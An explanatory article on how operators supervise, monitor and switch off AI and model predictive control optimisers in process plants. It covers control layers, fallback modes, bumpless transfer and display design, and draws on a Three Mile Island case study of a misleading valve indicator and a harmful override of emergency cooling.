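# How plant operators understand, supervise and switch off AI control systems

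## How an AI optimiser fits into a plant's control system

Refineries, chemical works, power stations and large cooling plants run largely on automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures and flows, and controllers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to hold those measurements near their targets. Some plants now add an AI optimiser, which is software that uses a learned or predictive model of the plant to choose the targets, or sometimes the valve positions, usually to save energy or make more product. Operators remain responsible for the plant while the optimiser runs. They watch the plant from a control room, answer alarms and take over when something goes wrong.

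An AI optimiser raises three practical questions. What must operators know to supervise it? How should the system show them that it is active and why it acts as it does? How can they hand control back to the conventional automation that ran the plant before, or to a person? The answers depend largely on where the optimiser sits among the plant's existing controllers, because those controllers remain when someone switches it off.

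### The tank and its controller

A hypothetical heated tank holding 50 tonnes of water can show the layers of a control system. Every hour, five tonnes of water at 20 °C flow in and five tonnes of warm water flow out to the next stage of the process. A steam jacket around the tank heats the water, which the next stage normally requires at 70 °C.

A temperature sensor in the tank and a valve on the steam pipe are at the bottom of the hierarchy, and a controller connects them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes these parts as a control loop, in which the sensor sends its measurement to the controller, the controller compares it with a target and works out a correction, and the valve makes the correction. The target, called the setpoint, is 70 °C here.

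The controller is almost certainly a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. King, in *Practical Process Control Part 1*, an introduction for chemical engineers, puts this algorithm at the core of nearly all such loops for about 85 years. It starts from the error e, the setpoint minus the measured temperature, and adds three terms to get the valve opening u:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

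If the target is 70 °C and the tank is at 68 °C, the first term opens the steam valve in proportion to the two-degree shortfall. If the tank stays at 68 °C, the second term keeps growing until the shortfall disappears. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants to suit the tank. The formula moves the temperature towards whatever target someone has entered, without using a forecast or the price of steam.

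Before such controllers existed, people did this work. The first large continuous plants, around 1920, had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical, according to Skogestad (2023) in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*. Operators can still control a valve themselves in manual mode, where they set its position directly and the controller's calculation has no effect. In automatic mode, the controller moves the valve and the operator only chooses the setpoint. *Practical PID Controller Features*, a textbook chapter, lists start-up, shutdown, emergencies and maintenance as the usual times to use manual mode. During maintenance, for example, a technician might disconnect the tank's temperature sensor. If the controller is still in automatic, it may read the dead signal as a very cold tank and open the steam valve.

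Many controllers also have a cascade setting, in which another device supplies the setpoint. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) describes a common use on a vessel much like this one. A slow outer loop monitors the temperature of the contents and sends a setpoint to a fast inner loop, which controls the temperature of the jacket. An AI optimiser usually connects to a plant in the same way, by sending a setpoint to a faster, simpler controller that works to reach it.

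### The control room, the optimiser and the safety system

A real plant has hundreds of loops. The distributed control system (DCS) connects them. It consists of the plant's main control computers, the local controllers they supervise and the operators' screens. On a screen, the tank's operator can read the temperature, setpoint, valve position and mode, and can change the setpoint or switch to manual.

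Someone still has to choose the 70 °C setpoint. If the next stage can accept anything between 65 and 85 °C and the price of steam changes through the day, the best setpoint changes too, and an optimiser above the DCS can recalculate it far more often than a person would. King describes the move to these upper layers as handing over part of the decision-making, with people defining a strategy and the software finding the setpoints that fit it. The operator's job changes from choosing a setpoint to judging whether the software's choice is sensible, which is harder for anyone who does not know what the software is optimising for or which limits it must respect.

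In his course slides *Plantwide process control*, Skogestad separates the control layers by speed. A fast layer keeps the process stable, and a slower one above it optimises for profit. He advises against merging them into one large optimiser, which would be best in theory but needs a detailed model of everything, responds slowly, handles uncertainty poorly and is expensive to maintain. Separation also makes it easier to hand control back. If the optimiser only sends setpoints, the PID controller keeps the tank under control when the optimiser is removed.

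An AI optimiser also depends on the control layers below it. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes each layer as resting on the one below, and King warns that software which adjusts setpoints can become an expensive mistake where the basic loops are poor. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) found learning methods both above the basic loops and inside them, where many tune or supplement a PID controller instead of replacing it. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) gave an ordinary PID controller settings that a learning system had discovered, and tested this in simulation. But if an AI optimiser moves valves directly, switching it off leaves nothing controlling them unless the plant has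 kept a conventional controller ready.

An optimiser can work with or without a person's approval. In advisory mode it recommends a setpoint of 74 °C, and the operator enters the number or ignores it. In closed-loop mode the setpoint goes straight to the tank's controller. The term "closed-loop" can be confusing because control engineers call any feedback loop "closed". The PID loop on the steam valve is a closed loop in this sense, regardless of what the AI is doing. The word "recommendation" can also mislead. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses it for settings that the building's control system accepted automatically once an operator had flipped a switch.

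| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the setpoint | Who or what moves the steam valve |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Nobody; the setpoint has no effect | Operator |
| Automatic mode, no AI | Operator | PID controller |
| Automatic mode, AI advisory | Operator, with the AI's recommendation | PID controller |
| Automatic mode, AI closed-loop | AI optimiser | PID controller |

In the last three rows the same device moves the valve, so an operator who watches only the valve and the temperature cannot tell whether the AI is in charge. The operator needs some other sign on the screen to maintain mode awareness, which means knowing which controller is acting and on what. This awareness matters most when something goes wrong. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies,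 urges caution with AI that acts directly on control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it.

A safety instrumented system is separate from the ordinary control system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. On the tank, it might be a second thermometer that shuts a separate steam valve at 95 °C, whatever the PID controller or the optimiser is doing. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* places safety in the control hierarchy, just above the instruments. NIST stresses that a failure of the ordinary control system should not impair the safety system, although some newer designs let the two communicate. The safety system is a last resort. It can stop the heating but cannot find a good temperature, and an optimiser could waste steam for weeks at 84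 °C without triggering it.

### How the optimiser chooses an action

Model predictive control (MPC), the older of the two main methods, has been used in industry since the mid-1970s and was common in refineries and petrochemical plants by the end of the 1980s, according to Skogestad. It relies on an explicit model of the process. For the tank, this is an equation that predicts the temperature over the coming hours for any planned sequence of steam flows. At each step, say once a minute, the software takes the latest measurements and searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost that keeps every forecast temperature between 65 and 85 °C. It sends the first move to the plant and discards the rest. A minute later it measures again and repeats the calculation, so that an error in one forecast does not build up unnoticed. If steam becomes expensive at noon, MPC may heat the tank at eleven,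 and an operator who cannot see the forecast will see the temperature rise for no apparent reason.

In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions on the plant, or on a simulation of it, and receives a score called the reward after each one. Over many trials it learns a policy, which is a rule that links each condition of the plant to an action. Bloor and colleagues illustrate this with a process whose temperature and concentration can each be low, medium or high. Choosing "high coolant flow" at medium temperature has a 90% chance of leading to low temperature and a 10% chance of leaving the temperature at medium because of a disturbance. The software has to find the rule that gives the highest total reward over time, even though no action has a certain result. For the tank, the condition would include the temperature, the inflow and the steam price, and the action would be a new setpoint.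 The reward would fall with every kilogram of steam used and every minute the water is too cool.

An AI optimiser can learn to predict the effects of actions and then search for the best one, instead of learning the control rule itself. Luo and colleagues trained neural networks to make these predictions. Every five minutes, their software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, predicted the energy use and later measurements for each, and discarded those likely to break a limit. It normally chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertain predictions. In 5% of cases, it chose a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result, so when the plant does something unexpected, the operator may be seeing an experiment.

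The same work shows that software can guarantee some operating limits but not others. It can guarantee that it will never request a setpoint above 85 °C, because it generates the request itself, but it cannot guarantee that the water will stay below 85 °C, because that depends on an accurate prediction. MPC has the same weakness when its model is wrong. Bloor and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee that control will be stable or hold the setpoint exactly, and plants need both. They see combining it with conventional control as the way to achieve this.

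Skogestad says more bluntly in his slides that machine learning needs too much data to be realistic for process control, and that nobody can train it on a plant that has not yet run. Data was indeed scarce for Luo and colleagues, who got only about 300 samples a day from each site, but they still ran their system at two live facilities for three months each. The objection therefore seems to be more about effort and cost than possibility, at least for cooling plants.

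### Three meanings of "reverting"

Suppose the optimiser has raised the tank to 80 °C and the operator wants to go back. That could mean three different things.

To deactivate the AI optimiser, the operator selects a normal setpoint of 70 °C, and the fallback PID controller follows that instead of the optimiser's setpoint. This can take seconds because only the source of the setpoint changes, but engineers must design the switch so that the valve does not jump. In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues describe, people could disable the AI at any time and return to rule-based control.

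Rollback replaces the current model or settings with an earlier version that worked. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so the plant's control software could behave slightly differently from one day to the next. Loading yesterday's version can take seconds if engineers have kept it ready, but identifying the last good version may take much longer. Rollback leaves an AI in charge, which is reasonable if the latest retraining caused the problem. It won't help if the cause is a faulty sensor, because the older model will receive the same false temperature.

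Physical return brings the tank itself back to 70 °C, and here software makes little difference. The PID controller shuts the steam valve almost at once, but 50 tonnes of water are still at 80 °C, and only the cold inflow can cool them. (Heat lost through the walls, or left in the jacket, would change the figures slightly.) Each hour the inflow amounts to a tenth of the tank, so after t hours the temperature is

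T = 20 + 60·e^(−t/10)

which reaches 70 °C when t = 10·ln(60/50), or about 1.8 hours. Some nine tonnes of water leave the tank too hot in the meantime, and no switch can call them back. Loading yesterday's model would not shorten the wait, because the steam valve is already shut.

Real plants show the same lag. Luo and colleagues alternated between their AI and the conventional controller, and excluded the first two hours after every handover from their comparison so that one controller's effects would not be counted as the other's. King gives the example of a tall distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. A change in heating at the bottom may take several hours to affect the product at the top. In the cooling plants, by contrast, a new water flow took hold within about five minutes. The lag depends on how much heat or material the equipment stores.

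The fallback therefore starts from whatever condition the optimiser left the plant in. For nearly two hours, the tank's operator would see a temperature well above the setpoint and a fully shut steam valve. Unless the screen clearly showed that the AI was off, the operator could easily conclude that it had failed to switch off.

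## Three Mile Island: a misleading indicator and a harmful override

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, some pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and over the next few hours the core of its second reactor partially melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* ranks it as the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power history, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

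The plant's automatic equipment followed fixed rules and used no AI. The emergency cooling started when it should have, but the operators then turned most of it off. They were influenced much more by what the control room showed them and what their training had prepared them to see than by how the automation reached its decisions.

### The valve and its light

Pumps in this type of reactor push water through the core and on to steam generators, where its heat boils water in a second circuit to make steam for the turbine. The water in the core circuit stays liquid only because its pressure is about 150 times that of the atmosphere. A tall tank called the pressuriser maintains that pressure. It holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure climbs too high.

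The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The core circuit could no longer shed its heat properly, so its pressure rose and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. Pressure then fell and the valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the core still needed water, but the circuit was losing it through the valve.

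The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's indicator light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, but it was still open and leaking. They could have stopped the leak at any point by closing a second valve on the same pipe, the block valve, but nobody did so for more than two hours.

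| Time from the start | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens | The light shows an "open" signal |
| 13 seconds | The valve should close but sticks open | The light shows a "close" signal |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically | Pressure is low and the pressuriser level is rising |
| 4½ minutes | Injection drops to a fraction of its full rate | Operators cut it back |
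| 8 minutes | Backup water reaches the steam generators | An operator finds two closed valves and opens them |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | A supervisor who has just arrived has the block valve closed |

The operators had other evidence of a leak. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but it had been running hot for weeks because of an earlier, smaller leak, so the reading seemed normal. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, according to the President's Commission, and several instruments went off scale because their designers had not intended them for accident conditions.

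Alarms made the search harder. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognised this problem during design but never resolved it. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and once jammed. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days. Operators used to that many had little reason to treat any one alarm as urgent. Operators also testified that a maintenance tag on the panel had covered the indicator light for one of the closed valves in the backup water supply.

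The relief valve's light showed the commanded state, which is what the control system had signaled the valve to do, but the operators needed to know the valve's actual state. The two usually match, so people come to treat one as the other, but they differ when something breaks. To display the actual state, a plant needs a sensor on the valve itself and a cable back to the control room.

The display for an AI optimiser can mislead operators in the same way. On the heated tank, an operator presses a button to turn off the optimiser and the screen changes to "AI off". If the screen shows only that the button was pressed, the tank's controller could still be following the optimiser's setpoint. A safer display would read back from the controller which setpoint it is using. It would also read back the steam valve's actual position, because the valve may not shut when the controller commands it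 to. The tank cools so slowly that its temperature is a poor early check on either the setpoint or the valve.

### Why cutting the cooling looked right

About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection system, which pumped emergency water into the core circuit at 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. Within about three minutes, the operators had cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The President's Commission concluded that if they had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

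The operators cut the flow of water into the reactor because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. No gauge directly measured how much water covered the core, so they judged the amount of water in the circuit from the pressuriser level. This works in normal running because the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, so any surplus or shortage changes the level in the pressuriser. Training had also taught the operators to keep that level within limits and above all to avoid "going solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely. Without its cushion of steam, the pressuriser can no longer absorb small changes in water volume, and pressure can jump sharply enough to damage equipment. The operators therefore took a high and rising level to mean too much water, and the obvious response was to pump in less.

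When a pressuriser leaks from the top, its water level no longer shows how much water is in the circuit. Steam escaping through the valve lowered the pressure in the tank and drew water up into it. The falling pressure also let water elsewhere in the circuit boil. Water left this core at roughly 318 °C. At 150 bar, water that hot stays liquid because its boiling point is 342 °C, but at 110 bar the boiling point is about 318 °C, so the same water begins to turn to steam without getting any hotter. Pockets of steam formed in the circuit and pushed more water into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was emptying.

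The operators could have worked out that the coolant was boiling, since the panel showed both its temperature and its pressure. But as the President's Commission pointed out, nothing on the panel directly indicated this. An operator would have had to think of comparing the two readings, look up the boiling point and distrust the level gauge while more than 100 alarms were sounding. The written procedures did not help much. The one for a stuck-open relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

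The operators at Three Mile Island had full authority to reduce the injection and could do so easily, but they did not know when reducing it was safe. They stepped in promptly, for a reason that matched their training, and turned a minor incident into a ruined reactor. Plants often describe human oversight only as a person's authority to step in, which does not cover whether that person knows when it is safe to do so.

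Three Mile Island doesn't show that operators should generally defer to automation, still less to an AI optimiser. The injection system was a safety system with one simple job, and it acted on a correct measurement. An optimiser relies on a model that can be wrong, and an operator who switches it off will often be right to do so. If the operator is wrong, the plant usually just wastes some steam, provided that the fallback works. A plant can therefore make an optimiser very easy to switch off and a safety system harder to throttle, and the two controls should not look alike. An optimiser is harder to judge, however, because an operator can learn in a minute that low pressure triggers emergency injection, but cannot learn an optimiser's forecasts in advance.

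### Whether to blame the operators

The President's Commission did not think operator error explained much about the accident, though other investigations had called it the fundamental cause. The Commission accepted the facts behind their view, including that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. But it said the operators' training was adequate for normal running and greatly deficient for serious accidents, and that even senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to deal with what they saw. Given all the deficiencies it had found, it thought an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

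The best evidence for the Commission's side comes from a different plant. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, on a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because of the rising level. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. It is hard to blame an error on the failings of individuals when two separate crews make it in the same circumstances.

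Several people understood the warning. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote, 13 months before the accident, that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators could make a similar error, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had separately analysed how level could rise while pressure fell. None of this reached the operators at Three Mile Island. One of them had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action. The President's Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety issues, and sometimes studied them, without changing anyone's instructions.

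The Commission's reading still leaves the operators some responsibility, because they had evidence that contradicted the light and did not act on it for more than two hours. The supervisor who had the block valve closed was looking at the same plant, but he had only just come on shift. It may have helped that he had not spent two hours believing the relief valve was shut. This is only one case, but it suggests that a second person who has not yet settled on an explanation can be useful in a long and confusing fault.

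### New displays, new training and a rule for stopping the injection

The President's Commission wanted some simple changes. Plants would indicate the actual position of valves, measure the full range of temperatures that an accident could produce, and use computers to display the key measurements clearly. Its members disagreed about whether to modernise control rooms completely, but agreed that a few fairly inexpensive improvements would have made this accident much easier to manage.

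The NRC set up its own group in May 1979, which published its first requirements that July and went on to produce the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report*. The July list required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed. It also called for a meter showing how far the coolant was from boiling, which is the comparison that the operators had been left to make in their heads:

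margin = boiling point at the present pressure − measured temperature

With the figures above, the meter would read 24 °C at 150 bar and zero at 110 bar.

The cost of a new indicator includes more than the lamp on the panel. NRC's *Task I.D*, a record of the control-room work that followed the accident, estimated about $10,000 for the alarms and indications in one improvement, and $300,000 for electrical penetrations, the sealed openings that carry cables through the reactor building's wall. This may be partly why designers settle for displaying a command, which is already available in the control room. The sum is tiny compared with the cost of the accident, which the President's Commission put at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the plant could be repaired.

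The NRC also required every plant to review its control room in detail, including the layout, the labelling of controls, the usefulness of the alarms and the lighting. *Human Engineering Guide to Control Room Evaluation* (Mallory, Fleger and colleagues, 1980) explained how to do this. Alarms took longer to fix, and four years after the accident the NRC was still publishing research on short-term improvements to annunciators, the panels of alarm lights, in *Near-Term Improvements for Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Annunciator Systems* (Rankin, Duvernay and colleagues, 1983).

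The President's Commission recommended that training put more emphasis on how a reactor works and on diagnosing complicated faults, with regular practice on control-room simulators. Before that, in April 1979, the NRC had instructed plants with similar reactors not to stop emergency injection based on the pressuriser level alone. Operators could still override the system, but unless other emergency pumps had taken over, they had to leave injection running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point.

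## Model predictive control: showing who is in control and handing control back

Operators in refineries and chemical plants have been switching model predictive control (MPC) on and off for decades. Qin and Badgwell (2003) surveyed MPC vendors and counted about 4,500 applications of linear MPC, the usual form, by mid-1999, nearly 2,000 of them in refining. An AI optimiser that sends setpoints to the same kind of plant can use the switches, timers and alarms that engineers built for MPC, but it also inherits their weaknesses.

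*MPC*, by Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, gives the usual interval between MPC's calculations as 30 seconds to 2 minutes, while the PID controllers below it act every few seconds or faster. MPC's manipulated variables are the setpoints it changes, and its controlled variables are the measurements it is meant to keep within limits.

### Switching the optimiser on

Before an optimiser takes over a loop, the control system must check that the loop is ready. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* describes the signals that a separate MPC computer exchanges with the DCS for this purpose. Some indicate which PID controllers will accept a setpoint from the MPC, and others indicate whether a controller's output has reached the end of its range. On the heated tank, engineers could use such signals to prevent the optimiser from starting while the temperature sensor is faulty or the steam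 valve is fully open.

The operator then selects the mode in which the loop takes its setpoint from the optimiser. In the system that Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003) documents, this only makes a request. The loop stays in its present mode until the higher-level software responds, for example by writing a setpoint. If the optimiser has crashed, the tank's loop stays in automatic at the operator's 70 °C setpoint, and the screen still shows automatic. The relief valve's light at Three Mile Island lacked such a check, because it changed as soon as the command went out.

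The DCS needs a way to detect that the optimiser has stopped. ABB mentions a "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows the MPC computer is working. Each beat restarts a watchdog timer in the DCS, and if the timer counts down to zero, the DCS takes back control of the loops. In Honeywell's version, if no new setpoint arrives within a chosen number of seconds, the loop changes to a backup mode that engineers selected in advance. For an optimiser that runs once a minute, a limit of 200 seconds would tolerate two missed calculations. Setting this limit to zero turns the protection off.

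A watchdog only detects that the optimiser has stopped sending setpoints. A wrong setpoint that arrives on time still restarts the countdown, so an optimiser with a bad model or a false temperature reading could run for weeks without triggering it. Plants need other protection against these errors, such as fixed limits on each setpoint or rules for leaving AI control like those of Google's cooling system. Honeywell's controllers apply their setpoint limits to any setpoint the higher-level software sends, but their output limits do not apply when that software writes valve positions directly. This is one more reason to let an optimiser choose setpoints and leave the valves to PID.

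An MPC that runs inside the DCS avoids some of this work. In Control's *DCS enter new territory, do more and better*, an engineer at the oil company Nexen says the company did not have to build watchdog timers and shutdown logic, among other things, for its embedded system. An AI optimiser that needs a bigger computer will probably sit outside the DCS, so somebody will have to build and test the timers and shutdown logic.

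Activation can also take months. *MPC in Statoil* (Strand, 2012) describes how the Norwegian oil company activated each new MPC step by step, testing different combinations of limits. Its optimiser for a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, gave advice from December 2011 to April 2012 before Statoil let it act in closed loop. The company had written an earlier version about 15 years before but never closed the loop, mainly because of product pricing and the mismatch between the model and the plant.

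### Releasing one variable or all of them

Engineers say a loop "sheds" when it stops taking its setpoint from software and drops to a simpler mode. If the optimiser's computer fails, all its loops have to shed. But if a single sensor fails, the optimiser can often drop the affected variable and carry on with the rest.

Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that when an operator takes only some variables away from MPC, it recalculates its plan with those that remain, so equipment that had nothing to do with the fault may start to move. Suppose an optimiser keeps a tank warm by adjusting both the steam flow and the cold inflow. If the operator takes over the steam during a cold spell, the optimiser can raise the temperature only by cutting the inflow, which reduces production. This may be the correct move even though the operator did not ask for it.

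The risk grows with the number of variables, which is one reason Forbes and colleagues see advantages in using several small MPCs instead of one large one. Operators' habits are another reason. *Switching off*, an article Boder based on a long career in advanced control, says that operators tend to switch off the whole controller when there is a problem and do not always isolate the faulty part. With several small controllers, most of the plant stays under MPC when that happens.

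Some MPC systems automatically switch off all or part of themselves. Darby and colleagues say that MPC commonly contains logic to switch off if it cannot find a way to hold a tank level steady, and that this makes it sensitive to spikes in the level measurement. Qin and Badgwell describe Aspen Target, an MPC product that adds a neural network to a linear model. The software calculates how reliable the network is under current conditions and, if reliability is low, gradually turns the network off and relies on the linear model. The setpoints still come from the same program, so a simple on/off light would show no change even though the operator is now supervising a different model.

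A loop that has shed may also return to computer control automatically. After a time-out, Honeywell's system keeps the request for computer control active so that the higher-level software can resume later without the operator. Changing the loop's mode cancels the request. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, for an instrument with a built-in PID controller, lists two versions of each fallback option, one that returns to computer control and one that does not, so engineers can choose. Automatic return is convenient after a ten-second network fault, but after a longer interruption the optimiser could take back control while an operator is still dealing with the problem. In those cases it seems safer to wait for a person to switch it on again.

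Everyone on shift also has to notice the release. In Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024), the engineer John Rezabek describes a refinery heater that nearly burnt out because they didn't. The heater was controlled by an ordinary PID loop, with no optimiser. It ran on fuel gas whose heating value changed sharply during start-up. When the heater's measured temperature rose past the top of the configured range, the PID controller switched to manual, as designed, and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Switching to manual was the control system's default response to such a reading, meant to protect the plant from faulty instruments. Rezabek warns that people may not discover settings like this until after the settings have caused trouble.

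An alarm would have been the obvious remedy. *UFC 3-430-11*, a set of US design criteria, requires a failed controller with no backup to go to manual, hold its last output and send out an alarm. AIChE's *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* recommends sending a message or alarm to the DCS whenever advanced control sheds. ISA-18.2, the industry's standard on alarm management, reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. If the tank's optimiser stops and the PID controller carries on at a sensible setpoint, a message will usually do. If the steam valve is left frozen in manual, somebody has to take charge of it at once, so that needs an alarm. Too many alarms at once can overwhelm operators, as happened at Three Mile Island, so if 30 loops shed together because one computer failed, one alarm naming the computer is far more useful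 than 30 separate ones.

### Handing over a valve without a jump

Bumpless transfer means switching controllers without making the equipment move suddenly. It matters most when the optimiser has been moving a valve directly and a PID controller has to take over.

Suppose the optimiser is holding the steam valve at 62% open. The tank is at 68 °C and the PID controller's setpoint is 70 °C, so the error is 2. The controller's gain is 1.5. Ignoring the term for the rate of change, its output is

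valve position = gain × error + stored term

The stored term is the integral part of the PID formula, built up from past errors. For the valve to stay where it is, the output has to equal 62 at the moment of transfer:

stored term = 62 − 1.5 × 2 = 59

Suppose nobody has updated the stored term since the PID controller last ran, and it is still 40 from the day before. The controller then calculates 1.5 × 2 + 40 = 43, and the valve drops from 62% to 43% in one step, losing nearly a third of its opening when the tank is already too cold.

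The controller would eventually correct this, but slowly. With a typical integral time of ten minutes, a steady error of two degrees adds 0.3 percentage points a minute to the stored term, so recovering 19 points would take over an hour. In practice the tank would cool, the error would grow and the valve would reopen sooner, but more cold water would go to the next stage.

The fix is to recalculate the stored term from the valve's present position before the PID controller takes over. *Pr 5350*, a device manual, describes a controller that adjusts its integral term in this way to keep its previous output when a bad input signal recovers. Another method is to keep the setpoint equal to the measured temperature while the optimiser is in control, which Honeywell calls process variable (PV) tracking. The error is then zero at the handover and the stored term has to be 62. The valve stays still,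 but the controller will hold the tank at 68 °C until someone enters 70.

Engineers can't assume that an AI optimiser will get any of this automatically. Honeywell's system manages the handover itself if the setpoint comes from one of its own standard control points. If the setpoint comes from any other program or computer, the user is responsible, according to the manual, for bumpless transfer and for stopping the stored term from building up while the controller has no effect on the valve.

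Bumpless transfer also preserves the optimiser's mistakes. If the optimiser had wrongly driven the valve to 95%, a perfect handover would leave it there, and the PID controller would then lower it gradually. An operator who switches the optimiser off because the valve is in the wrong place may prefer an abrupt correction.

### Choosing the setpoint after the handover

In the more common arrangement, the optimiser only sends setpoints, so the PID controller never stops running and its stored term is already right. The remaining decision is which setpoint it should follow. For example, the optimiser's last setpoint for the tank might be 80 °C, the operator's last entry 74 °C from three weeks ago, and the engineers' default 70 °C.

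| Fallback | Setpoint after handover | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | 80 °C | The optimiser was healthy and only the connection failed | The optimiser's last choice was the problem |
| Return to the operator's last value | 74 °C | The operator chose it recently | Conditions have changed since then |
| Ramp to a default | 80 °C, falling gradually to 70 °C | Nobody is free to choose a value | The default is out of date, or the ramp is too fast |

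Holding the last value causes the least disturbance and is usually the best choice for a short fault. But an optimiser's setpoint suits only the conditions it was calculated for. If the optimiser raised the tank setpoint to 80 °C to store heat before steam prices rose at noon, holding 80 °C all afternoon would waste steam at the higher price.

Falling back to the operator's last setpoint has the advantage that a person once judged that value sensible. But the more reliable the optimiser is, the more outdated the value is likely to be, because the optimiser may run for months without anyone entering a new one. A plant that uses this fallback should show the stored value and its date next to the switch.

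A ramp avoids both the stale number and the sudden change. If the tank's setpoint dropped from 80 to 70 °C in one step, the PID controller would shut the steam off for nearly two hours and then turn it back on. If the setpoint instead ramped down over four hours, at 2.5 °C an hour, the steam could stay on throughout at about half its earlier rate, which is easier on the boiler that supplies it. Honeywell's controllers can ramp a setpoint in a straight line once an operator or a program enters the target and the time. For this to happen at every fallback, engineers would have to write the program and keep the default up to date.

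"Hold" can mean holding a setpoint or holding a valve position, which are very different. *udc 3300*, the manual for a Honeywell controller, lists options including automatic mode at the last setpoint, manual mode at the last output and manual mode at a preset failsafe output. If the tank gets too hot, the PID controller still responds when the setpoint is held, but nothing responds when the output is held, as happened with the refinery heater.

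### What the screen should show

All these arrangements create modes, and people lose track of which one is active. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots working with cockpit automation. They used the term "mode error" for an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. Pilots had particular trouble when the automation changed mode without a direct command from them. The refinery crew had the same trouble with the heater, since they had no reason to look for a change that none of them had made.

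Older control systems give the operator little help. The Honeywell display shows "P-" next to a loop's mode if a program controls the setpoint, and a blank space if the operator does. A flag records that a loop has shed, but it clears at the next mode change, so an operator who responds by changing the mode also erases that record. Anyone who comes on shift later will need a separate log to find out what happened.

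Yokogawa's instrument keeps the loop's target mode separate from its actual mode, which lets a screen show that the operator asked for computer control but the loop is in automatic. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes a window with three indicators together: the mode, what the loop is doing at the moment (such as ramping its setpoint) and any fault. For an optimiser with several variables, a plant could put similar information in one table. The entries here are invented, for a tank whose optimiser has more to adjust than the temperature:

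| Variable | Written by | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature setpoint, 80 °C | Optimiser | Free to move | None |
| Inflow setpoint, 5 tonnes an hour | Optimiser | At its upper limit | Operator entered the limit at 09:10 |
| Stirrer speed, 40 rpm | Operator | Released at 14:32 | Speed sensor failed |
| Steam pressure setpoint, 6 bar | Operator | Optimiser requested, not active | Optimiser has not replied |

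The second row matters because the optimiser can no longer use a variable that has reached a limit, and the operator may be able to help by widening that limit. If the operator doesn't know the variable is at its limit, the optimiser appears to be ignoring a problem.

A table like this works for four variables but not for 100. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed how operators supervise MPC and found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, gave them poor support for monitoring it, diagnosing problems or adjusting it. They designed a new display that made the relationships easier to see. Few similar designs seem to have followed. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* (2021) reports a lack of development in tools for viewing MPC at work, and *L1a Visualization Example*, a set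 of slides from the University of British Columbia, lists the 2002 design as the only solution found in the literature.

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the values that MPC predicts, so that they can see where it is taking the process, and highlighting the limits that keep a measurement off target. Neither addition needs new theory. They don't fully explain individual moves, which is a harder problem, but they would answer many of the questions that lead operators to switch MPC off.

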